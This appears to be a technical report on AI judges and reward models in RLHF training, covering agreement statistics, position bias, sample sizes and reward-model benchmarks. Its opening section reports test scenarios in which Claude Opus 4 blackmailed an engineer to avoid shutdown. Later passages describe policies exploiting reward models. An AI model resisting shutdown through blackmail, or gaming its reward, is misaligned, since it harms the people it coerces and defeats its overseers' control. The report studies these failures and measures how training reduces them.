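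*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic turns the constitution into training data. The research aimed to fix a failure seen in fictional test scenarios. In the best-known scenario, a model working with a company's email learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research. Both accounts attribute the failure to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training used RLHF data from ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools to act with.

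Kutasov and colleagues first generated scenarios that, like the tests, tempted Claude with an unethical shortcut, and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had declined. An AI judge with written instructions selected the transcripts. The rate of bad behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training worked even worse, which they believe was probably because that model was poorly calibrated for such situations. This shows a weakness in a reward model built for chat, but it doesn't show that people would have chosen badly, because the experiment had no human raters to compare with.

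A dataset called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma, not the AI, did far better. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to disrupt more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests automating reversible measures so they happen quickly and requiring human approval for serious ones.

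To make this data, Claude derived scenarios from parts of the constitution, then wrote and improved the user's message. It drafted an answer and rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. The rate of bad behavior was about 1% with the final rewrite and 19% without it. Researchers designed the process and wrote its instructions, but in the steps they describe, no person compares or approves individual answers.

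Anthropic also trains models on documents about the constitution before they learn to chat. Claude writes these documents in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with fiction about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, training on more than 300 million tokens of this material cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A version with more emphasis on the stories cut it from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues say these methods supplement reinforcement learning and don't replace it.

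They tested the models in three ways:

- Scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.
- An automated assessment that looks for a wider range of misaligned behavior.
- Questions about the constitution, some testing whether the model knows the text and others asking about its own values.

Here "held-out" means only that the test situations differ from the training data, and none of the three tests measures human preference. This hardly matters for blackmail, because most people would agree that the model shouldn't do it. It matters more for the power-grid answer, because some engineers might value Claude's refusal to give a number and others might find it useless. Having a judge compare the answer with the constitution doesn't show Anthropic how many would take each view.

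The method worked on the failure it targeted. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in untested situations.

### Why developers replace raters, and why some still pay for them

Human preference data is slow to collect as well as expensive. Lambert says a typical smaller contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. At one to ten dollars per label, that buys 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. Buyers discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still settling the instructions, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. They can also need to book mathematics or code work weeks ahead. Meanwhile, the policy keeps changing, and preference labels are most useful when they are "on-policy",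 meaning they compare responses from the model being trained or a closely related one. An AI judge can start labelling a new version's responses as soon as they are generated.

Smaller teams often have no choice but to use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model. Lambert notes that no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so many newcomers start this way.

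Developers also want standards that people can read. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public text lets outsiders judge whether a strange response is a mistake or intended, gives employees something definite to argue about, and makes model behavior more predictable. A large set of preference labels offers none of these benefits. But these are reasons to have written rules, and human raters can follow written rules too, such as the detailed instructions OpenAI gave its InstructGPT labelers.

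As in the 2022 work, using an AI judge lets developers change the rules without collecting new labels. NVIDIA trained the judge in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* to apply whatever principles it receives. After each round of reinforcement learning, staff look for weaknesses in the policy and can then give the judge a new principle without retraining it.

Ordinary crowdworkers also can't easily tell whether a long proof is correct or whether a software agent has fixed the right bug. Developers use tests and reference answers for such tasks where they can. According to Lambert, the other main uses for paid human work today are writing prompts and creating tasks at the limit of what models can do. People doing this work influence what the model trains on but don't necessarily judge its output.

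The best argument for continuing to buy preference labels is that policies learn to exploit reward models. NVIDIA found that its models did this more often as they grew more capable, especially when the reward model was smaller. Judges that reason in writing helped, but "substantial failure cases" remained, so NVIDIA built a larger judge and trained it on more data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* doesn't report how much of the added data was human. Fresh human labels have a clear advantage here because they can cover newly learned exploits. HelpSteer3 dates from 2025, so a judge trained on it alone would have no human labels for the exploits that a 2026 policy has learned.

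Companies with popular products can collect preferences from their own users more cheaply than from paid labelers. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert writes that companies vary in whether they train on these votes or only use them to compare models. None of the counts in the table includes this feedback. Users judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves and may favor the answer that agrees with them, a problem that paid labeling can avoid.

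## Measuring an AI judge against held-out human labels

However small a pipeline's human share, its developer can set some human labels aside to test the AI judge. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of preference pairs on which the judge picks the response that the human picked. Lee and colleagues compute it as:

agreement rate = (1/D) · Σ 1[jᵢ = hᵢ]

D is the number of pairs, jᵢ is the judge's pick on pair i, and hᵢ is the human's. The term in brackets counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If the judge gives a soft label, its pick is the response with the higher probability. An example with five pairs:

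| Pair | Judge's probability for A | Judge's pick | Human's pick | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | A | A | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 | A | A | 1 |
| 3 | 0.55 | A | B | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | B | B | 1 |
| 5 | 0.04 | B | A | 0 |

The judge matches the human on three pairs out of five, an agreement rate of 60%. It gave the human's choice nearly even odds on pair 3 but only a 4% chance on pair 5. The agreement rate counts these two mismatches equally, although they would affect training very differently. The judge's labels imply a reward gap in favor of the response the human rejected, of 0.2 on pair 3 and 3.2 on pair 5.

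### Google's PaLM 2 judges

Lee and colleagues released their study in 2023 and published it in 2024. Its AI judges are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it measured both how often the judges agreed with people and how much people liked the policies trained on the judges' labels.

Lee and colleagues tested versions of Google's PaLM 2 as judges on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled pairs for each task. The best agreement rates were 78.0% for summaries of Reddit posts, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. Detailed instructions with written reasoning worked best for summaries, a short instruction with written reasoning for helpfulness, and a short instruction with two worked examples for harmlessness. These prompts beat the simplest one by only one to three points. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to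 69.8%. The published rates are probably a little too high, since Lee and colleagues chose the prompts using the same pairs.

The judge's size made a bigger difference. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with people 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8%, and the smallest 62.7%.

Part of this gap came from position bias, the judges' tendency to favor one position. When Lee and colleagues ran each pair in both orders, the largest judge picked the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21%, and the smallest on 56%. In those cases, the largest judge nearly always picked the first summary, while the two smaller ones nearly always picked the second.

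Averaging the two runs cancels a constant lean toward one position. If a judge gives a summary 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the averaged label is 60%. A judge that responds only to position would give it 80% and then 20%, and the 50% average carries no information about quality. If the averaged label was no better than a coin flip whenever a judge favored the same position in both runs, the smallest judge would have matched people on about 79% of its other pairs, and the largest on about 84%. Position bias would then explain most of the 15-point gap between the two judges.

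### What people thought of the trained policies

Human raters split evenly between RLAIF and RLHF on summaries. On helpfulness, they preferred RLAIF 52% of the time, which isn't significantly different from 50%. For harmlessness, raters assessed each reply separately and judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model.

Much of the apparent improvement in summaries from RLAIF and RLHF came from longer summaries. Their summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, respectively, compared with 132 for the starting model. When Lee and colleagues estimated what raters would have preferred at equal length, RLAIF's win rate over the starting model fell from 71% to 59%, and RLHF's from 73% to 61%. The two methods still performed about equally well.

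The harmlessness result shows that a judge can disagree with many human labels and still produce a policy that people rate well. The judge disagreed with the human label on about 28% of the harmlessness pairs, yet raters found the policy trained on its feedback safer than the one trained on the human labels. Those labels came from the Anthropic dataset, in which researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, so the judge's choice may have been better than the human label in some of these cases.

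It is less clear how much a higher agreement rate improves the policy. Lee and colleagues trained two summary policies on labels from the same PaLM 2 model, using a prompt that reached 76.1% agreement for one and a prompt that reached 78.0% for the other. People preferred the second policy 59% of the time, or 55% after the length adjustment, which suggests that a gain of about two points in agreement can improve the policy. But a policy trained on the smallest judge's labels beat the starting model 68% of the time, even though that judge's agreement was only 62.7%. The figure for the largest judge was 71%, which was not significantly higher. After the length adjustment, both figures were 59%.

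This mismatch may arise because an agreement rate doesn't separate random errors from systematic bias. Lee and colleagues caution that their direct test involved only two policies. The reward model trained on labels from the better prompt also matched held-out human preferences less often than the other reward model, 74.2% against 77.9%.

### How to read 78%

Lee and colleagues compare their 78% with the 73–77% rate at which people agreed with each other on the same dataset, and by that standard the judge did as well as a person. The range comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI project that created the dataset. Labelers hired by OpenAI agreed with its researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

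However, the judge had an easier test because Lee and colleagues kept only summary pairs on which the rater strongly preferred one side. OpenAI's raters had marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the kept pairs had scores of 1, 2, 8 or 9. The human figures cover all levels of confidence, leaving out only pairs on which someone was indifferent. OpenAI also estimated a confidence level for each labeler above which it expected 80% agreement with its researchers, so a fair human figure for the filtered pairs may be closer to 80%. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a newer judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, also matched fewer human labels on this dataset as the raters' confidence fell.

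An AI judge can agree with human labels more often than two people agree with each other. Suppose that on every pair of responses, 84% of people would pick the same one. Two random people then agree 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of the time, but a judge that always picks the popular response matches a random person 84% of the time. The highest possible score is lower if the disagreement is concentrated in certain pairs. If everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and people split evenly on the rest, two people still agree 73% of the time, but no judge can score above 73%. A developer with only one label per pair can't tell which case applies.

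The majority vote of several labelers is a better standard than a single label. When OpenAI took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with its researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But measuring judges against a majority vote also makes them look better than individual people. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people comparing persuasive arguments agreed with each other only 56% of the time, while the AI judge matched their majority vote 72% of the time. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) points out that such comparisons are asymmetric, because a majority vote removes some of the noise in individual labels.

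Even when the human labels are a good standard, a judge may disagree with them because the rater made a mistake, because the rater and the judge reasonably value different things, or because the judge is wrong. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a person worries about a girlfriend who hasn't started college. The judge was clearly wrong to criticize one summary for claiming that she had graduated, since the summary actually mentioned her "lack of college graduation". If the judge had instead preferred a fuller summary to a shorter one, the mismatch could have been a difference in taste.

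When the judge and a human rater disagree on a pair, a developer can have several more people label it. If they agree with the judge, the first rater probably made a mistake. If they agree with the first rater, the judge is probably wrong, and an even split suggests a matter of taste. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Much of their disagreement may have come from details that one person had missed, although discussion can also push people to conform.

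The direction of the mismatches can also show whether a judge is consistently stricter or more lenient than people. In the drug discovery study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the human majority about the completeness of seven of the 30 answers, and it was stricter all seven times. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of all seven going the same way would be 1 in 64. The judge followed the exact wording of its grading instructions, while people considered whether the answer was useful in practice.

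### Agreement by chance

A judge can also match people by luck. Cohen's kappa is a common correction:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the human kept their overall rates for each label but chose independently. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If the developer shuffles the order of the two responses and there are no ties, p_e is about 0.5 and kappa only rescales the agreement rate, so 78% agreement gives a kappa of 0.56.

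Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, adds information when one label dominates. If people call 90% of replies harmless, a judge that calls every reply harmless agrees with them 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) shows a milder case, comparing judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini. Both kappas are imprecise because the sample is small.

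Kappa can mislead when it is calculated on different pairs from the agreement rate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark with 2,391 human-labeled comparisons. Agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance agreement, which they estimate at about one third, can't explain the whole gap. At that rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.77, but they report 0.51. They calculated the agreement rate only on pairs where the human chose a winner, while kappa appears to include human ties as well. If so, the low kappas partly reflect how poorly the judges predict ties.

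### Results by type of prompt

An overall rate can hide large differences between tasks. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to label Chinese and English training data for a model at Tencent. People then checked 500 pairs from each main category, excluding ties.

| Type of prompt | Agreement with the original method | Agreement after checking final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | 78% (method unchanged) |
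| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Other tasks, such as summaries and reasoning | 57% | 57% (method unchanged) |
| All | 59% | 68% |

On multiple-choice questions, the judge did no better than guessing. It tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers even when they were wrong. In the revised method, the judge first compared each final answer with a known correct one, and every correct answer ranked above every wrong one. A developer who had tested the original judge only on open questions would have seen a result of 78% and had little reason to add this step.

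The errors carried over into the trained policy. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on the original labels to the starting model, with a win rate of 58%. But they found 58.3% of its replies satisfactory, down from 62.9% for the starting model, a net loss of 11 replies on 240 prompts. For example, when a user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting model simply gave it, while the trained policy quoted much more of the poem and added an explanation with mistakes.

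Newer judges are much better at recognizing correct answers. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labeled by which answer is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues measured 96% agreement with those labels for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 67%.

### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Agreement with people's preferences has improved less. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no difference between GPT-4o (83.2%) and GPT-5.4 (83.6%), although GPT-5.4 was released nearly two years later and scored more than 14 points higher on JudgeBench. One likely explanation is that the human raters disagree with each other too often for a better judge to score much higher on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues also turned off the built-in reasoning of several newer models, including GPT-5.4, and leaving it on might have changed their scores.

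Other recent measurements vary widely, partly because they use different human standards. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares judges with single votes from visitors to Arena. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers professional work graded by experts. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) uses conversations with people who have dementia, and *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) uses research ideas.

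| Source | Human standard | Judge's agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench labels, human ties excluded | 79–85% | Not given |
| *Hidden Measurement Error* | One visitor's vote | 67% for a single judge, 72.5% for an averaged score | Not given |
| *GDPval* | Expert graders | 66% | 71% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Majority vote | 72% | 56% |
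| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Majority of three, ties allowed | 81% | Kappa of 0.52 |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Human labels, ties allowed | 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 65% for Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% |

The last row shows how much ties affect measured agreement. Two people gave the same verdict on research ideas 44% of the time but picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. Most of their disagreements involved a tie. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 picked the opposite winner from people on 10% and 7% of comparisons. A developer who counted only opposite picks as disagreements would report at least 90% agreement from the same data that give 64% or 65% here.

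A fairer test is to treat the judge as one more rater. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests whether a judge's kappa with individual annotators falls within the range of the annotators' kappas with each other. On 1,994 items with three human annotations each, the annotators' average kappa was 0.80. Of 54 judges, 23 fell within the human range and four were above it.

Position bias persists in some newer judges. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated tests but favored one position about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose each position almost equally often. A judge with an even split can still be biased on individual pairs, though, because flips toward the first position cancel flips toward the second in the average.

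In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, pairs of responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most stable judges changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the order of the two responses was swapped. Such pairs are unusually close, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which had judges compare how easy texts are for students, finds that position bias occurs mostly on close pairs. Position bias therefore matters for training, where many pairs are also close.

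In the advertising study, Ai and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B on some of the human preferences, and it predicted the held-out ones better than any of the eight larger judges. The larger judges therefore disagreed with people partly because they missed a pattern in people's choices, not just because the human labels were noisy.

### How many human labels a test needs

An agreement rate measured on a sample has a margin of error. For a rate p on n independent pairs, the 95% interval is about:

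p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a judge agrees with human labels on 78% of 500 pairs, the 95% margin of error is ±3.6 points, a range of about 74% to 82%. That is precise enough to distinguish the largest PaLM 2 judge from the smallest, but not to detect a small decline in agreement. Halving the margin requires four times as many pairs.

Suppose a developer replaces its judge and wants to know whether agreement has fallen from 78% to 76%. If each judge labels a separate sample, the number of pairs needed per judge is:

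n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). With p₁ = 0.78 and p₂ = 0.76, the test needs roughly 6,900 pairs per judge, or nearly 14,000 human labels in all. A fall this small could be worth detecting, since the two prompts that differed by only 1.9 points produced policies people could tell apart.

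The developer needs far fewer labels to compare two judges if both score the same pairs. Otherwise, one judge may happen to get harder pairs or more careless raters, and the test has to be large enough to average out those differences. When the judges share pairs, a mislabeled or very close pair affects both, and only the pairs on which they differ help show which judge is better.

In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on 82% of comparisons. If two judges that always choose a winner agreed that often, 1,000 shared pairs might divide as follows:

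| | New judge matches the human | New judge doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge matches the human | 680 | 100 |
| Old judge doesn't match | 80 | 140 |

The old judge scores 78% and the new one 76%. The 680 pairs that both got right and the 140 that both got wrong say nothing about the difference between them. The whole comparison rests on the other 180 pairs, which split 100 to 80. If d is the share of such pairs, the number needed is approximately:

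n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · d / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the two judges differ on 18% of pairs (d = 0.18), the comparison needs about 3,500 pairs with one human label each, a quarter of the labels that separate samples would require. Two versions of the same judge might differ on only 5% of pairs, which would reduce the number to about 1,000.

The savings are largest for expert work. In *GDPval*, an expert took an average of 109 minutes to grade a piece of work for the first time, which cost about $86. At that price, 3,500 labels would cost about $300,000, and 14,000 about $1.2 million.

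These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but developers often draw several from the same prompt. The advertising benchmark has 1,548 comparisons for each way of presenting the ads, six from each of 258 conversations. If the judge misunderstands one conversation, it may get all six wrong. When matches within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,548 comparisons are only as informative as 774 independent ones.

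Developers who use another company's model as a judge also have to watch for changes to it. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it. A developer that saves the judge's verdicts on a fixed set of human-labeled pairs can rerun the judge later and compare the results without buying new labels, but the set becomes outdated as the policy being trained changes.

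## Reward-model benchmarks: what they test and what they predict

Developers can test a reward model or AI judge on a public benchmark instead of collecting held-out human labels. A benchmark contains fixed prompts, each with one response marked as best and one or more marked as worse. A model's score is the share of prompts on which it ranks the best response first. This score measures agreement with human preferences only if those preferences determined which response was marked as best, and in most of the main benchmarks they did not.

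### Scoring one item

In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), most items have four responses. One item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response concludes that it is acute and scalene. The other three call it obtuse, and two of them state that 80° is more than 90°.

Suppose a reward model gives the correct response 0.9 and the wrong ones 1.4, 0.3 and −0.2. It ranks a wrong answer first, so it gets no credit, even though it placed the correct response above two of the three wrong ones. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, write this kind of score as:

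accuracy = (1/|S|) · Σ 1[max r(x, y⁻) < r(x, y⁺)]

S is the set of items, y⁺ is the best response to prompt x, and the maximum is over the worse responses y⁻. Random scoring would rank the best response first on 25% of four-response items and 50% of pairs.

Published scores for the same benchmark can use different formats. *RM-OPD* (2026) and *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split each four-response item into three pairs, and the reward model above would get two of the three right. If a model's errors were independent, 90% accuracy on pairs would correspond to 73% on four-response items. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) averages over both response orders to reduce position bias, as Lee and colleagues did.

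RewardBench 2 also has 102 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. Its benchmark score is higher if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

### Where the correct label comes from

The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), has 2,985 pairs in its four main categories. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), 1,431 of them test reasoning, 740 test safety and 814 test chat. In many chat pairs, the response marked as best is simply the one from a stronger model. In 40 others, an AI judge had scored one response 9 and the other between 2 and 5. The coding pairs contrast working code with buggy code. People checked the pairs but did not vote on which response they preferred.

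RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts and pairs a correct response with a deliberately flawed one. *FastGuide* (2026) describes the flaws as a small but decisive error, unsafe guidance or a needless refusal. Each response is written in three styles that differ in length and formatting, so there are nine comparisons per prompt. In the hard comparisons, the correct response has the plainer style. JudgeBench instead pairs two responses from the same model, one of which is objectively correct.

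About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 came from real conversations with chatbots and had not been published before. It would be easy to assume that the labels were human too, but Malik and colleagues used a different method for each type of item:

- **Factuality (475 items):** GPT-4o judged which responses were accurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree. Disagreements removed about 30% of the items.
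- **Precise instructions (160):** a program checked whether each response followed a rule such as "Answer without the letter u".
- **Mathematics (183):** the most common answer among several models became the reference, and researchers then checked every item.
- **Safety (450):** GPT-4o applied written rubrics, and people checked the results.
- **Focus (495):** a model rewrote the prompt slightly, so that the worse responses answer a different question.
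- **Ties (102):** the researchers wrote the items with some help from AI models.

Malik and colleagues avoided preference votes because they consider votes too subjective a target. They also found that reward models spot planted factual errors more easily than errors models make naturally. Just over half of the factuality items still use planted errors, because natural errors alone would have given a smaller set.

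Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, object to planted errors because such errors differ from those a reward model encounters during training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes that 6,120 people cast on Arena when comparing responses from 20 models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and programs mark each response as correct or incorrect.

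Newer benchmarks haven't returned to human votes. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, states that no human subjects took part in its data collection. For *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met a user's stated criteria and another that avoided them. People then rated all 5,660 answers and sent the poor ones back for rewriting. The older benchmark RMB took its labels from an AI judge.

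| Benchmark | What decides the correct response | Human preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Stronger model, judge scores, correct answers and planted bugs, with manual checks | None in the four main categories |
| RM-Bench | Planted errors, unsafe advice or needless refusals | None |
| JudgeBench | Checkable answers | None |
| RewardBench 2 | Models, programs and planted flaws, with some manual checks | None |
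| PPE, preference part | Votes by Arena users | All 16,038 |
| PPE, correctness part | Programs | None |
| RMB | An AI judge | None |
| Personalized RewardBench | Whether the writing model followed the user's criteria | None, though people rated every answer |

Researchers also use held-out labels from HelpSteer3 as a benchmark. These labels and the preference part of PPE can be used to check a reward model against human preferences. Scores on the other benchmarks mostly measure whether a reward model recognizes errors that the benchmark designers could define in advance.

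### Picking a response and training a policy

Reward models have two main uses, and RewardBench 2 predicts performance much better in one than in the other. In best-of-N selection, a policy writes N responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from an early version of Tülu 3, on prompts from seven tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. This is expected because best-of-N selection is nearly the same task as the benchmark.

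They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, always starting from that same Tülu policy. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine skill tests. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Model the reward model was built from | Its training labels | RewardBench 2 score | Score with best-of-16 | Policy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu labels, flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
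| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very low benchmark score was a useful sign that a reward model would produce a weak policy. Above roughly 50, though, higher scores did not clearly lead to better policies. Nine Tülu-based reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

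The last two rows are the most informative comparison because those reward models had the same training labels, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The Llama-based model scored five points higher on the benchmark and was the best of all 17 at picking responses, but it barely improved the policy when used as the source of reward. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated such runs with a weaker KL penalty.

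They conclude that the reward model should come from the same model lineage as the policy. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages here, even though both descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. The experiment used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, so it didn't test, for example, a Qwen reward model with a Llama policy. Policies also did somewhat worse, scoring 57.0 and 58.5, when their reward models were built from Tülu but trained only on Skywork's data, which suggests that a mismatch in prompts matters too.

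Malik and colleagues don't establish why lineage matters. It may matter because a reward model judges a policy's responses more accurately when both were trained from the same starting model. In best-of-16, an error only affects which existing response is chosen, whereas reinforcement learning can amplify it.

Human labels in the benchmark wouldn't have exposed the problem. The Tülu-based and Llama-based reward models in the last two rows scored 62.9% and 63.2% on PPE's human votes. Those votes compare responses from 20 other models, and neither score measures how well a reward model suits the policy being trained.

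The correlation also depends heavily on which reward models a study includes. In the published results, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the trained policies' performance is about 0.7 across all 17 reward models. Without the three reward models trained on flipped labels, it is about −0.7, largely because the five mismatched reward models had high scores but produced policies that performed poorly.

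### Similar scores, different policies

In an even clearer case, Lai and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B policy with rewards from Qwen3-14B and another with rewards from RRM-32B. These two AI judges had scored within a point of each other on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and the preference part of PPE. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

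Lai and colleagues traced the difference to the judges' reasoning. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and one response is kind while the other is clinical. A judge can correctly choose the kind response but cite its bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained by such a judge can earn reward by adding bullets. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had a rationale that missed the real reason, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

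Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used to train policies, ordinary accuracy correlated with the policies' results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. Counting a choice as correct only if its rationale was also sound raised the correlation to 0.92 or more. This result is promising but rests on a handful of judges, some of which they had trained to give sound rationales. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference rationales and decided which of the judges' rationales matched them. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may explain part of the original difference.

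Shang and colleagues give a more general reason for weak correlations, which is that some ranking errors hardly affect training. In policy-gradient training, a response generally becomes more likely if its reward is above the policy's current average. In the earlier triangle item, a wrong answer got 1.4 and the correct one 0.9. If the policy's average reward for that prompt is 2.0, training discourages both answers and the ranking error does little harm. If the average is 0.5, training encourages both answers, but it encourages the wrong one more strongly.

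The experiments used 13 reward models and four small policies. An adjusted score, which ignores errors on responses below the policy's average, usually predicted the policies' improvement better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The main experiment used another reward model in place of the true reward, so the results don't directly measure what people would have preferred.

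Ma and colleagues report that Personalized RewardBench better predicts how trained policies perform, but the evidence is thin. They compared how six reward models ranked on the benchmark with how the policies trained with those models ranked. Before training, the policy scored about 0.14.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Rank | Policy's score after training | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
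| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 0.14 | 4 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 0.17 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 0.09 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 0.08 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 0.33 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Here there are six models and the squared differences add up to 22, so the correlation is 0.37. For best-of-16 selection it is 0.26. Two older personalized sets, drawn from Arena and PRISM, had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.14 across the two uses.

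With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. None of these correlations comes close. The smallest InternLM2 model, which did little better than guessing on the benchmark, trained the second-best policy. Leaving out that model would raise the correlation from 0.37 to 0.90. Ma and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs per topic, but that precision doesn't make up for having only six models to rank. They also trained a very small policy with no KL penalty and scored it with an AI judge, conditions that may not resemble a normal training run.

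*PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counseling conversations, reports a correlation of 0.70 between its scores and best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. It scored the best-of-N results by their word-level similarity to a counselor's reference answers. The difference between the correlations is too small to show that the specialized benchmark predicts better.

Frick and colleagues went further than the other studies by putting trained policies on Arena and collecting human votes. They found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results.

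### Contamination and saturation

A reward model can score well on a benchmark because it has already seen the prompts. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias, notes that Skywork had to remove 4,957 pairs from a popular training set because they overlapped with RewardBench's prompts, leaving about 80,000 pairs. Models trained on the earlier version would have had an unfair advantage.

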